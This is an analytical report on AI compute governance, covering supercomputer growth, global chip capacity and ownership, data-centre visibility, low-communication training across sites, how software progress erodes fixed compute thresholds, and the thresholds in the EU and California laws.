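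Weaker chips aren't always a handicap, either. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Amazon pays about $4,000 for each Trainium2, because it designs the chip itself, while an H100 sells for more than $20,000. Amazon planned to have about a million Trainium2s running by January 2026 at New Carlisle, Indiana, for the AI company Anthropic. In March that site was the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch AI, with 690,000 H100-equivalents. Each of its chips had only about two-thirds the speed of an H100 and less than a third that of Nvidia's newer B200, so a cap on chip speed at the H100's level would have allowed all of them. Combining many weaker machines was also a familiar approach, since people were building supercomputers from ordinary computers around 2000.

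### The growth of the largest machines

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, assembled data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They included systems that were on one campus, used chips suitable for AI training, and had at least 1% of the speed of the fastest AI supercomputer of their time. They found these systems through web searches, company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and records of notable AI models. They calculated growth rates from the 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they started up.

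The speed of these leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (90% interval 2.4 to 2.7), doubling every nine months. The number of chips per system and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, which together give about 2.5. Speed per chip rose faster than the 38% a year that Pilz and colleagues cite for 16-bit calculations on AI chips in general, probably because the owners of the largest systems buy the best chips available. Hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, and power demand doubled each year. The largest traditional supercomputers had improved by a factor of only 1.45 a year since 1994, and Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to specialised chips and much faster growth in spending.

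In January 2019 the leading supercomputer was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. It had 27,648 chips, cost about $200 million in today's money and drew 13 megawatts. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, built by xAI (now SpaceXAI). It had 200,000 chips, its hardware cost about $7 billion, and it required 300 megawatts. Colossus was more than 50 times as fast as Summit.

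But a gain of that size over six years is only about 1.9 times a year, well below 2.5. Summit was one of several machines from 2017 and 2018 that were far above the later trend, so the growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. Pilz and colleagues started in 2019 because they had too little data from earlier years, and they acknowledge that including older systems would probably lower the growth in chip numbers. They add that those early machines mostly served scientific research and were rarely used in full to train a single model. The higher rate therefore describes commercial AI since 2019 better than it describes supercomputers over a longer period.

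The growth of these machines accounts for most of the growth in training compute. Between 2018 and 2024, the compute used to train the largest models grew 4.2 times a year, because the leading company-owned systems became 3.0 times faster each year, measured at each chip's fastest number format, and the largest training runs lasted 1.4 times longer each year. Throughout the period, the largest company-owned system was about ten times as fast as the largest known training run required. Developers used the remaining capacity for experiments, smaller models and serving customers. A cap on cluster size at half the speed of the largest machine would therefore have left room for all of those runs.

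The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and it probably covers government systems better than private ones, because governments publish more. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat its figures for China as lower bounds. The growth rates are more reliable than the totals, because companies tend to announce their largest systems, and the dataset includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs.

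If the trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would perform 2×10^22 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. It would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Pilz and colleagues thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money, but no existing industrial site used anywhere near that much power.

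The industry has been ahead of this projection so far. The largest known AI data centre in November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is about 1.5×10^21 operations per second at 16 bits. The projection, which starts from Colossus in March 2025 and grows 2.5-fold a year, would have put the leading machine at only about 9×10^20 by then. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI have each held it.

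Growth seems likely to slow a little. Meta expects to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at its Hyperion site by January 2028, and another site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, may reach 3.5 million two months earlier. The step from Colossus 2 to Hyperion would be a 2.5-fold increase in 14 months, or a doubling about every 11 months. A company could still announce a larger site, but sites of this size take about two years to build, so any that opens by early 2028 probably has to be under construction already.

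### The world's total capacity

Epoch AI estimates the total from chip sales. For companies such as Nvidia and AMD, it divides revenue from AI chips by the estimated average price of each model. For Google's chips, it starts from the revenue of Broadcom, the company that has them manufactured. Its figures for Amazon's chips are the least certain and rest mainly on the size of two data centres and on analysts' reports. For most chip models, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. The total covers chips that makers have delivered, some of which may not yet have a data centre to run in, and it doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired.

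The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that this method gave a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average power consumption of New York City, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

Later totals have to be inferred. In April Epoch AI estimated that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported from Epoch AI's data that more than 60 large sites had 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, about 27% of the compute then deployed. That implies a total of 44 million, but some of those sites were still under construction, so the 12 million may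 include chips that weren't running yet. The world's total in July was probably between 35 and 44 million. The lower figure assumes that the 20 million grew for seven months at 2.6 times a year, the latest rate that Li reported.

Epoch AI has published two growth rates that seem to conflict. Total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, but the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The total is a stock, the sum of all the chips sold so far, while quarterly sales are additions to it. If sales begin at S and grow by a constant factor r every quarter, the total after t more quarters is

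S(1 + r + r² + … + r^t) = S(r^(t+1) − 1) ÷ (r − 1)

Once t is large, this total also grows by a factor of r each quarter. The total can therefore grow at a different rate from sales for a while, but if sales keep growing steadily, the two rates end up the same.

The 3.3 and 2.5 figures differ mostly because they cover different years. Only the higher figure includes 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, when companies rushed to buy the new H100. Epoch AI's figures for individual chips add up to sales of about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023, nearly six times as many. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* quotes Epoch AI as saying it fitted the 3.3 figure to quarterly sales. If so, the two rates differ only in the period they cover.

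The better figure for a forecast is 2.5, because it leaves out a surge that is unlikely to recur. It may be slightly too high or too low. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a pause between chip generations, as Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. Meanwhile, Broadcom delivered about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

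The chips in Epoch AI's data for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The data for those years omit some makers but include Nvidia, by far the largest. Colossus 2 alone now has nearly that much capacity, and Broadcom delivered more than that in three months.

### Who has the chips

About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. These shares come from customs records and estimates of domestic production. Pilz and colleagues found similar shares in March 2025, 75% for the United States and 15% for China, though their data covered far fewer machines.

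Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a lower share for China, just over 5% at the end of 2025. It counts chips by owner and excludes smuggled ones, which one estimate puts at more than 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024. Even several times that number would be a small part of the world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies can also rent computing capacity abroad, so the location and ownership of chips are weak evidence of who uses them.

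Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All except Meta rent out part of it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Governments and universities have fallen behind. In data from Pilz and colleagues, companies' share of AI supercomputing rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The fastest publicly owned machine, El Capitan in California, was 22% as fast as Colossus.

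Capacity is less concentrated among the companies that develop the leading models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five of them were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
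| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five add up to about 6.1 million, or roughly 30% of the world's total at the time. Most AI compute was therefore used for other things, such as recommending videos, running other companies' models or serving cloud customers. OpenAI's capacity had grown 17-fold in two years. In 2025, it used about half of its compute for research and training and the other half for inference.

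This means that a regulator could get reports on most of the world's AI chips from a few companies. But it also means that organisations that have never trained a large model own a lot of hardware that could train one.

### Why large sites are easy to see

Companies can get around the slowness of individual chips by joining them together, but the result is a huge industrial site. A large AI data centre needs land, a high-capacity connection to the power grid or its own generators, and rows of outdoor cooling equipment. Epoch AI finds and measures these sites using satellite images and building permits. By September 2026 it was tracking 86 of them, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI data centers*. Its staff have estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

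Outsiders often learn of a site long before it has any chips. For example, SpaceX has proposed a campus of up to 6 gigawatts in Cochise County, Arizona. Elon Musk named it Colossus 3 in November 2026. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that SpaceX expects $3.6 billion of grid upgrades. The county was due to vote on the plan on 9 December, and Arizona's attorney general had asked for a delay. A government building in secret would not hold a public vote, but it would still need the land and power for a site.

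The largest sites are becoming easier to spot. Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Capacity has grown faster than power because chips have become more efficient, performing about 1.4 times as many operations per watt each year.

Better efficiency also makes any fixed amount of computing easier to hide. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needed for a given speed fell by about 25% a year. At that rate, a machine as fast as the first Colossus, which used 300 megawatts in 2025, would need only about 70 megawatts by 2030, as much as many ordinary data centres use.

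Smaller clusters already attract little notice. Ten thousand H100s, enough to reach the European Union's training threshold in a month, need about 14 megawatts with their supporting equipment, or as much as some 11,000 American households use on average. The 16 H100s at which the draft treaty would begin supervision need about 22 kilowatts, as much as 18 households, and would fit in a small office, where no satellite would find them. At a site of any size, satellite images can show the buildings and the cooling but not whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions.

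### Training across distant sites

A company that can't get enough power in one place may want to spread a training run over several. Pilz and colleagues expect this to become more common as single sites run into the limits of the power grid. The obstacles are latency and bandwidth.

Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through glass fibre. Tensor parallelism requires 400 exchanges for each piece of the batch in a model with 100 layers, so over that distance the delay alone would add at least 2 seconds per piece. It therefore has to stay inside one building. Data parallelism suits long distances much better because its copies communicate only once per step, but each exchange is large. A model with 100 billion weights has 200 gigabytes of gradients, which would take 16 seconds to send over a link of 100 gigabits per second. If the computing for each step took 10 seconds,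 the chips would spend most of their time waiting. A link a hundred times as fast would cut the transfer to 0.16 seconds. Such a link is expensive, but a company that spends billions on chips may be able to afford it.

The alternative is to communicate less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). It builds on federated learning, in which many phones or other devices train a shared model while each keeps its own data. In DiLoCo, every site has a complete copy of the model and trains it alone for a fixed number of steps, say 500. The sites then average the changes in each weight since the last exchange, use the result to update the shared model, and start again. In the example above, a 16-second transfer would follow 5,000 seconds of computing, adding about 0.3% to the training time.

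The method works well at small scale. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that earlier work had trained models with up to 10 billion weights this way and cut communication by a factor of up to 500. With up to eight copies, models trained with DiLoCo predicted text as well as those trained with ordinary data parallelism, even when each exchange took several seconds. But most of those studies measured only how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed actual tasks.

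Less communication can also make the model worse, because the copies diverge between exchanges and the average of several different models isn't necessarily a good one. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this loss of quality as a trade-off for communicating less, but also cites evidence that DiLoCo can equal or beat ordinary training for the same compute.

The largest of these models are far behind the frontier. A model with 10 billion weights has less than a fiftieth as many as PaLM had in 2022. Training it on a trillion tokens would take about 6×10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the European threshold. DiLoCo reduces only the traffic between sites. Each site still has to hold and train a complete copy of the model, so training the largest models this way would require a large cluster with fast links at every site.

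## How growth overtakes a fixed limit

Faster chips weaken a limit on the number of chips, but not a limit on total computing power. Suppose a government lets anyone run up to 16 AI chips without supervision. When chips become twice as fast, an owner can replace all 16 and double their compute without breaking the rule. If the rule instead allows 16 H100-equivalents, the owner may run only eight chips that are each twice as fast as an H100, so the amount of compute allowed stays the same.

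Software progress weakens both rules, because better training methods and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If a new method halves the compute that an ability requires, 16 H100s can do what used to take 32, whatever unit the law uses.

The table uses a factor of 3 a year for software progress, near the low end of the estimates. The hardware rates are the long-run trends in speed per chip and in the number of chips in leading AI supercomputers.

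| What the limit counts | What weakens it | Combined growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in a cluster, or chips made | Faster chips (1.36×) and software (3×) | 4.1× |
| Speed of a cluster, in FLOP/s | Software (3×) | 3× |
| Compute of a training run, in FLOP | Software (3×) | 3× |
| Speed of a single chip | Aggregation of more chips (1.6×) and software (3×) | 4.8× |

Some ways around a limit give a one-time gain rather than yearly growth. If cluster speed is capped, a developer can train for longer or link several permitted clusters. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. One such site, using H100s at 40% utilisation, performs about 6×10^25 FLOP in a year, so 16 of them would reach 10^27, the level at which Aguirre would ban training.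 Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors also limit the links between chips. Inspectors could allow fast links within groups of 128 chips, but restrict each group's outside connection to a speed that is enough for sending text to users and too slow for sharing gradients.

As hardware gets cheaper, more people can afford to break a fixed cap on training compute. Renting enough H100s to reach 10^25 FLOP cost about $16.5 million in March 2026. If price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year and rental prices fall accordingly, the same run will cost about $1.7 million in just under six years. Inspectors enforcing a cap at that level would then have to monitor everyone who could spend that amount.

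### How long a limit lasts

These growth rates give a rough date at which a limit stops working. Let G be the gap, which is the compute that some ability requires today divided by the compute that the limit leaves available. Software progress divides the requirement by s every year, and growth in the permitted hardware multiplies the available compute by h. After t years the gap has shrunk to G ÷ (s × h)^t. The limit fails when this reaches 1, so

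t = ln(G) ÷ ln(s × h)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

For example, suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, and that nobody supervises clusters of up to 16 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 2×10^23 FLOP in a year, or 1/500 of the amount needed. If the limit counts FLOP/s, h is 1 and only software closes the gap. If it counts chips, h is 1.36.

| Software progress per year | Years until a limit in FLOP/s fails | Years until a limit in chips fails |
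|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| 10× | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 60× | 1.5 | 1.4 |

If software improves at the lowest rate, faster chips shorten the time the limit remains effective by more than a year. At the highest rate, they make almost no difference, because software progress overtakes the limit before chips have improved much.

The formula also shows that tightening a limit adds relatively little time. Cutting the permitted cluster from 16 H100s to one makes the gap 16 times as large, but adds only 2.5 years if software progress is 3 times a year, 1.2 years at 10 times and eight months at 60 times. Slowing software progress is much more effective. If it fell from 3 times a year to 1.7 times, the limit in FLOP/s would last almost 12 years instead of 5.7.

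These estimates depend on assumptions that could easily be wrong. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous ability requires. If the true figure is 10^27, the limit lasts 2.1 years longer at the slowest of the three rates and one year longer if compute grows 10 times a year. The formula gives the date when a year-long run would be enough, so the finished model would arrive up to a year later.

It also assumes that the owner of 16 chips knows the latest methods. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, and any delay before a method leaks or someone rediscovers it makes the limit last that much longer. On the other hand, a training limit doesn't cover what people do with a model afterwards. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that developers can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute by running it for longer on each problem. The most important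 assumption is that software improves at a steady, known rate.

### How researchers estimate software progress

Researchers express software progress as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given ability. If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the training compute, they say it triples "effective compute", which is the actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay that reviews the estimates, describes two ways to measure the rate of progress. One is to choose a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and calculate how fast the compute needed fell. The other is to use data from many models to fit an equation that relates ability, compute and date.

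The figure of 3 times a year comes from an equation of this kind. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) studied the initial training of models between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The interval for the halving time is about 2 to 22 months, which is equivalent to between 64 and 1.5 times a year. The best-known low estimate is therefore consistent with the high ones.

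Other estimates fall close to it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a guess of about 4 times a year in 2025 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a result of about 3 times from Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They reached the figure of 3 by looking only at models with published weights, to exclude the effect of competition on prices, and dividing out the falling price of hardware. The agreement between the three numbers is weaker evidence than it looks, since one is about training, one about the cost of running models, and one is a guess. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put models that had taken different tests on a common scale and found somewhat faster progress, though broadly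 consistent with earlier work.

The figure of 60 times a year comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American non-profit whose staff drafted the treaty on superintelligence. The analyst combined Epoch AI's estimates of the training compute of models from 2023 to 2025 with the models' scores on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each score, the analyst drew a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. The average slope, weighted by the analyst's judgement of each line, gave about 60 times a year. The median slope gave 16 times, so the choice of average changes the answer almost fourfold. The analyst's forecast for the following year was 20 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

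Most lines of this kind are based on only a few points. The Epoch AI essay mentions cases in which the same method gives a rate of 30,000 times a year, which nobody believes. Fitted equations have other problems. One assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given date, and the economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

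Much of the remaining disagreement is about which gains to count. Ho and colleagues left out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason, write code or follow instructions. MIRI included it, along with gains from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the stronger model's ability with 3% of the compute. A commenter on the LessWrong version of MIRI's analysis thought that 60 times was too high but that 3 times was too low, because studies of initial training leave out distillation and post-training.

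Someone catching up with an existing model can use all these savings, so a rate well above 3 seems right for a limit meant to stop others from copying an existing ability. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so if a ban prevented anyone from training one, this saving would be lost and a lower rate would apply. The Epoch AI essay's best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

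The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a cleaner measurement of software progress on a small scale. Entrants train a small language model to a set accuracy on eight H100s as fast as they can. According to 4o4 AI's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, which summarises an analysis by the evaluation organisation METR, entrants set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The chips stayed the same, so the whole gain, about 6.6 times a year, came from software. But the contestants optimised for one small model and one target, and some of their tricks may not work on larger models.

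### Data, scale and bursts of progress

If software became 10 times as efficient each year, the software behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, would be about a million times as efficient as the software behind GPT-2, from 2019. The two models' designs don't differ enough to make that plausible. The Epoch AI essay suggests that better data explains much of the gain. Developers now filter their training text heavily and use other models to write some of it, targeting the tasks they care about.

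The other explanation is that some methods help more as training runs get larger. One set of experiments compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, most of it from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the last five factors of ten are extrapolation.

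Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that saves a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 in a run of 10^20. If many methods behave like this, the overtaking formula is too pessimistic about small clusters, because savings measured on the largest models would overstate what the owner of 16 chips could gain from the same methods. Better data, though, may help small runs as much as large ones.

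The newest evidence comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the initial stage of training, and the loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

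Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so this is not yet an estimate of software progress. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw objected that public information already explains the break. For two years, OpenAI had failed to make its pretraining runs larger. Then, in about March 2026, it released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, OpenAI applied a backlog of improvements and also began to use compute it had not been able to use well before. gw calls this the explanation to beat but does not claim to be certain of it.

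The slow years may be misleading as well. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) guessed that a year's improvement in the loss was then worth less than a 3-fold increase in compute, partly because companies had turned to better data and post-training, which can improve the quality of a model's work much more than its loss. Whichever account is correct, progress at a single company can come in bursts, so a regulator who sets a threshold using the average rate could find it outdated within months.

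### Whether limits on compute slow the research itself

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a hardware limit might slow the software progress that undermines it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how large this effect could be. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the models those were based on. He used the paper that introduced each innovation to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. Then he counted how many innovations would have fit under caps of various sizes.

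Very strict caps would have blocked only about half of these algorithmic advances, whether the caps limited total operations to the level used to train GPT-2 or hardware to eight H100s. The Transformer experiments ran on one machine with eight P100s, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. In total, they took about 4×10^19 FLOP, or 28 hours on one H100 at 40% utilisation. The FlashAttention experiments ran on hardware about as fast as two and a half H100s.

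A quarter of the innovations took almost no operations to develop, because they only made the same mathematics faster and could be checked without training a model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training data structures over many chips, required the equivalent of about 50 H100s, so a cap of eight H100s would have blocked it even though a cap on total operations would have allowed it.

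Among innovations that used significant compute, the number of operations grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, and the speed of the hardware grew by a factor of 2.1. If these trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. Barnett thinks that caps at those levels, a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used for their leading models in 2025, might slow research. But researchers may be using more compute simply because they have more. The number of operations in an experiment rises with the hardware available, and a team under a cap would probably run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones earlier.

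The study is also biased in the other direction, because it counts only published experiments. Failed attempts, and later tests of whether an idea works in large models, could take far more compute. The study omits post-training and everything that companies keep secret. It also counts all innovations equally, although two changes may account for most of the measured gain. One of those two, the Transformer, would have fit under any cap that a government is likely to impose. Barnett concludes that only very tight limits on compute would slow this research dramatically, and that governments wanting to slow it would need other measures as well.

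### The thresholds in law

The European Union requires developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose more about safety, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

Larger training runs bring more models over a fixed threshold every year. Longterm Wiki reports that Epoch AI had identified over 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. The number must be higher now, because training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, it rises from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in 17 months. Ansari points out that the AI Act contains no formula for updating its threshold.

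There is no comparable public count for 10^26, since most companies keep their training compute secret. Anthropic partly disclosed its own in December 2026, when co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI ability. The total includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A reply to that post points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Claude Mythos and Fable, to have exceeded 10^26.

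California's threshold therefore misses models that were among the best in the world when they came out, little more than a year after the law passed. This roughly matches the estimates of software progress. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP in September 2025 would take about 3×10^25 in December 2026 if the requirement fell by a factor of 3 a year, and about 7×10^24 if it fell by a factor of 10. At the faster rate, a model with that ability could fall below the European threshold too.

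Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported the Californian law, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. This is hard to check because Anthropic doesn't know its rivals' figures. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

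### Hooker's criticism and the replies

The computer scientist Sara Hooker had predicted this kind of problem in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so the thresholds then in use would probably fail to reduce risk. Small models often outperform much larger ones from a few years earlier. Better data, post-training and extra compute at the time of use all improve a model while adding little or nothing to the training compute counted under the law. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

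OpenAI and Anthropic are now discussing a limit that more efficient pretraining would not weaken. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on levels of pretraining loss and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A more efficient method would reach the agreed level sooner, but the limit would still apply. For that reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered loss a much better measure than compute alone, but doubted that it was exactly the right one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but noted that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A limit on loss would also be harder to enforce from outside,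 because inspectors need the model to measure its loss, whereas they can count chips and estimate their power use without the owner's help.

A government could keep measuring the limit in compute and lower the threshold regularly. To hold the permitted ability constant, it would have to cut the threshold tenfold every two years if software progress is 3 times a year, every year if it is 10 times, and every seven months if it is 60 times. Each cut would bring more clusters, and smaller ones, under supervision. Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. By the overtaking formula, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would be within reach of one H100 in about eight years if software progress is 3 times a year, or about four years if it is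 10 times.

Restricting research would address the cause, and the formula suggests that it could delay AI for longer than any cut in the threshold. Barnett expects governments to need some such restriction to hold AI back for more than a few months. They could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Fairly few people can advance the leading models, so a government would have trouble recruiting many of them into a secret programme unnoticed. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states that keep inspectors out of military data centres may also keep them out of classified laboratories. Restrictions on people would also matter much less if AI systems did the research, which McCandlish expects to happen increasingly.

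Other writers accept that small clusters will become more capable and argue that regulators should focus on the most advanced models at any given time. Efficiency gains also help the developers with the most compute, who can use the same methods in much larger runs. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that some people would obtain small amounts of unregistered compute even under an international agreement. They think the agreement could still govern the most powerful models, which they consider likely to be the main source of risk to international security.

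The growth rates partly support this. Suppose better software triples everyone's effective compute each year. A leading developer whose training compute also grows fivefold a year gains a factor of 15 in effective compute, while someone with a fixed budget gains a factor of about 4.5 from software and cheaper chips. They need 1.8 years to match one year of frontier progress, so they fall further behind. Methods that work better in large training runs would widen the gap further.

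A lead of several years is reassuring if the danger comes from having the strongest model, because it gives governments and companies time to use strong models for defence, for example to repair software before attackers with weaker models can exploit it. The lead helps much less if an ability is dangerous at a fixed level, as the ability to design a pathogen might be, because small groups would still reach that level on roughly the dates that the formula gives.

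Anthropic's disclosure weakens the argument in another way. If several leading models took less than 10^26 FLOP, their lead came largely from methods and data, and someone who learned the methods could build comparable models without an enormous cluster. backslashN raises this problem for "Plan A", a proposal that treats publishing new methods as safe because regulators would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. The frontier would have to advance fast enough to stay ahead of unmonitored compute, and backslashN fears that this compute is already close to dangerous.

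A limit can also follow the frontier only if the frontier keeps moving. A ban on training above a fixed level would hold the leading developers at that level while better software helped everyone else move closer to it. Governments that want to supervise the strongest models can therefore use this reply to Hooker, but those that want to stop stronger models from being built cannot.

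## How little hardware a dangerous AI system might need

A government that wants to prevent a dangerous AI system by limiting hardware has to set the limit below what the system needs. If the system needs a hundred thousand AI chips, inspectors can watch a few dozen large sites, but if one gaming computer is enough, they would have to watch millions of homes.

Nobody knows how much hardware a dangerous AI system would need, even to within several factors of ten. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* states that a single Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s, is almost certainly safe, while the world's ten fastest supercomputers could almost certainly run an extremely powerful AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work). The essay adds that engineers can use uranium safely because they know how much of it starts a chain reaction,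 and that computing has no equivalent science.

### Training a model and running it

Training takes many chips mainly because the model has to process so much text. At six operations per weight for each token, training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6×10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, this would take one H100 about 480 years, or 10,000 H100s less than 18 days.

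Running the finished model, which has 100 billion weights, takes two operations per weight for each token. Generating ten tokens a second, faster than most people read, therefore takes 2×10^12 FLOP/s, or about 0.2% of an H100's peak. Memory is the tighter constraint. The model fills 200 gigabytes with 16-bit weights and needs three H100s, though it fits on one with 4-bit weights.

Barnett writes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the top open models come to about 1 terabyte. Thirteen H100s can hold that much. The draft treaty on superintelligence would supervise only clusters of 16 or more, so a group could run such a model unsupervised. Barnett's plan allows this because he doesn't consider existing models catastrophically dangerous. If somebody trained a model that was, governments would have to find and monitor even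 small clusters. Deleting the model might not help, because a state could not prove to its rivals that no copy survived.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European threshold imposes no duties on inference, and neither did the American order that has since been revoked. In the paper's example, extra inference cuts the training compute needed for an ability from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP. The developer then needs a smaller cluster for training, but each user needs more hardware or more time.

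### Estimates from the brain

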